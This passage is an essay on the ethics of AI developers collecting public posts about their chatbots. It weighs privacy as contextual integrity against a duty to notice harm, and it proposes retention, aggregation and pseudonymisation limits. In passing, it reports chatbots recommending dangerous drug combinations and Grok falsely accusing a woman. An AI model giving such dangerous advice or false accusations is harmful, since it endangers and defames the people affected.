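The simplest argument for collecting posts is that the people who wrote them chose to publish them. Anyone who wants a small audience can use private messages or a restricted account. It would also be odd to let journalists and rival companies read a complaint but forbid the company that can fix the problem from reading it.

The usual objection is that people post for a particular audience even when anyone can look. It rests on what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, the idea that information should move in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. A person who tells a forum for GPT-4o users that the model helped with their depression is talking to people in a similar position. OpenAI's staff could read the post without breaking any rule, but the person who wrote it might reasonably feel wronged if it appeared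 in a presentation about customer retention.

This objection is a good reason to restrict some uses, but ignoring the post can also wrong someone. If several users report that a chatbot recommended a dangerous combination of drugs, a developer that ignores the reports to protect their privacy leaves the next user at risk. The woman whom Grok falsely accused in July 2025 would probably not have wanted xAI to avoid reading about it. The European code of practice also favors paying attention to such reports when they concern serious incidents.

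Developers have a duty to notice harm, which justifies reading posts and storing some long enough to investigate. They can fix the fault without quoting an author by name or training on the author's words, so the duty doesn't justify either. So people who want developers to listen and people who want them to collect less may disagree less than it seems.

### Limits in practice

A developer can delete the posts quickly and keep the totals for years. A total such as "forty complaints about refusals on Tuesday" usually identifies nobody, but "one complaint from a nurse in Malta" might, so the developer needs to merge small groups before anyone publishes the figures.

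The developer needs the posts themselves only for as long as the investigation takes. Detecting a modest rise in complaints can take about four weeks, so deleting posts after 90 days would leave roughly two months to find the cause. To avoid counting one person twice in that time, the developer can replace each username with a code. It can then destroy the key when it deletes the posts. It should also check regularly for posts that their authors have deleted, and delete its copies of them.

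Staff should not try to find out who wrote a post, for instance by matching it to a customer account. The EDPB notes that a company that doesn't need to identify people is not obliged to gather extra information about them just to comply with the GDPR. Without identifying the authors, the developer can't learn how typical they are. If someone seems to be in danger, staff can reply to the post or use the platform's reporting tool.

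Looking for fake accounts conflicts with these limits because it means examining each account's history. A developer can skip that check when it only wants to know whether a fault is real. When it needs to know how many people reacted, it can check a random sample of accounts and store only its estimate of the share that are fake.
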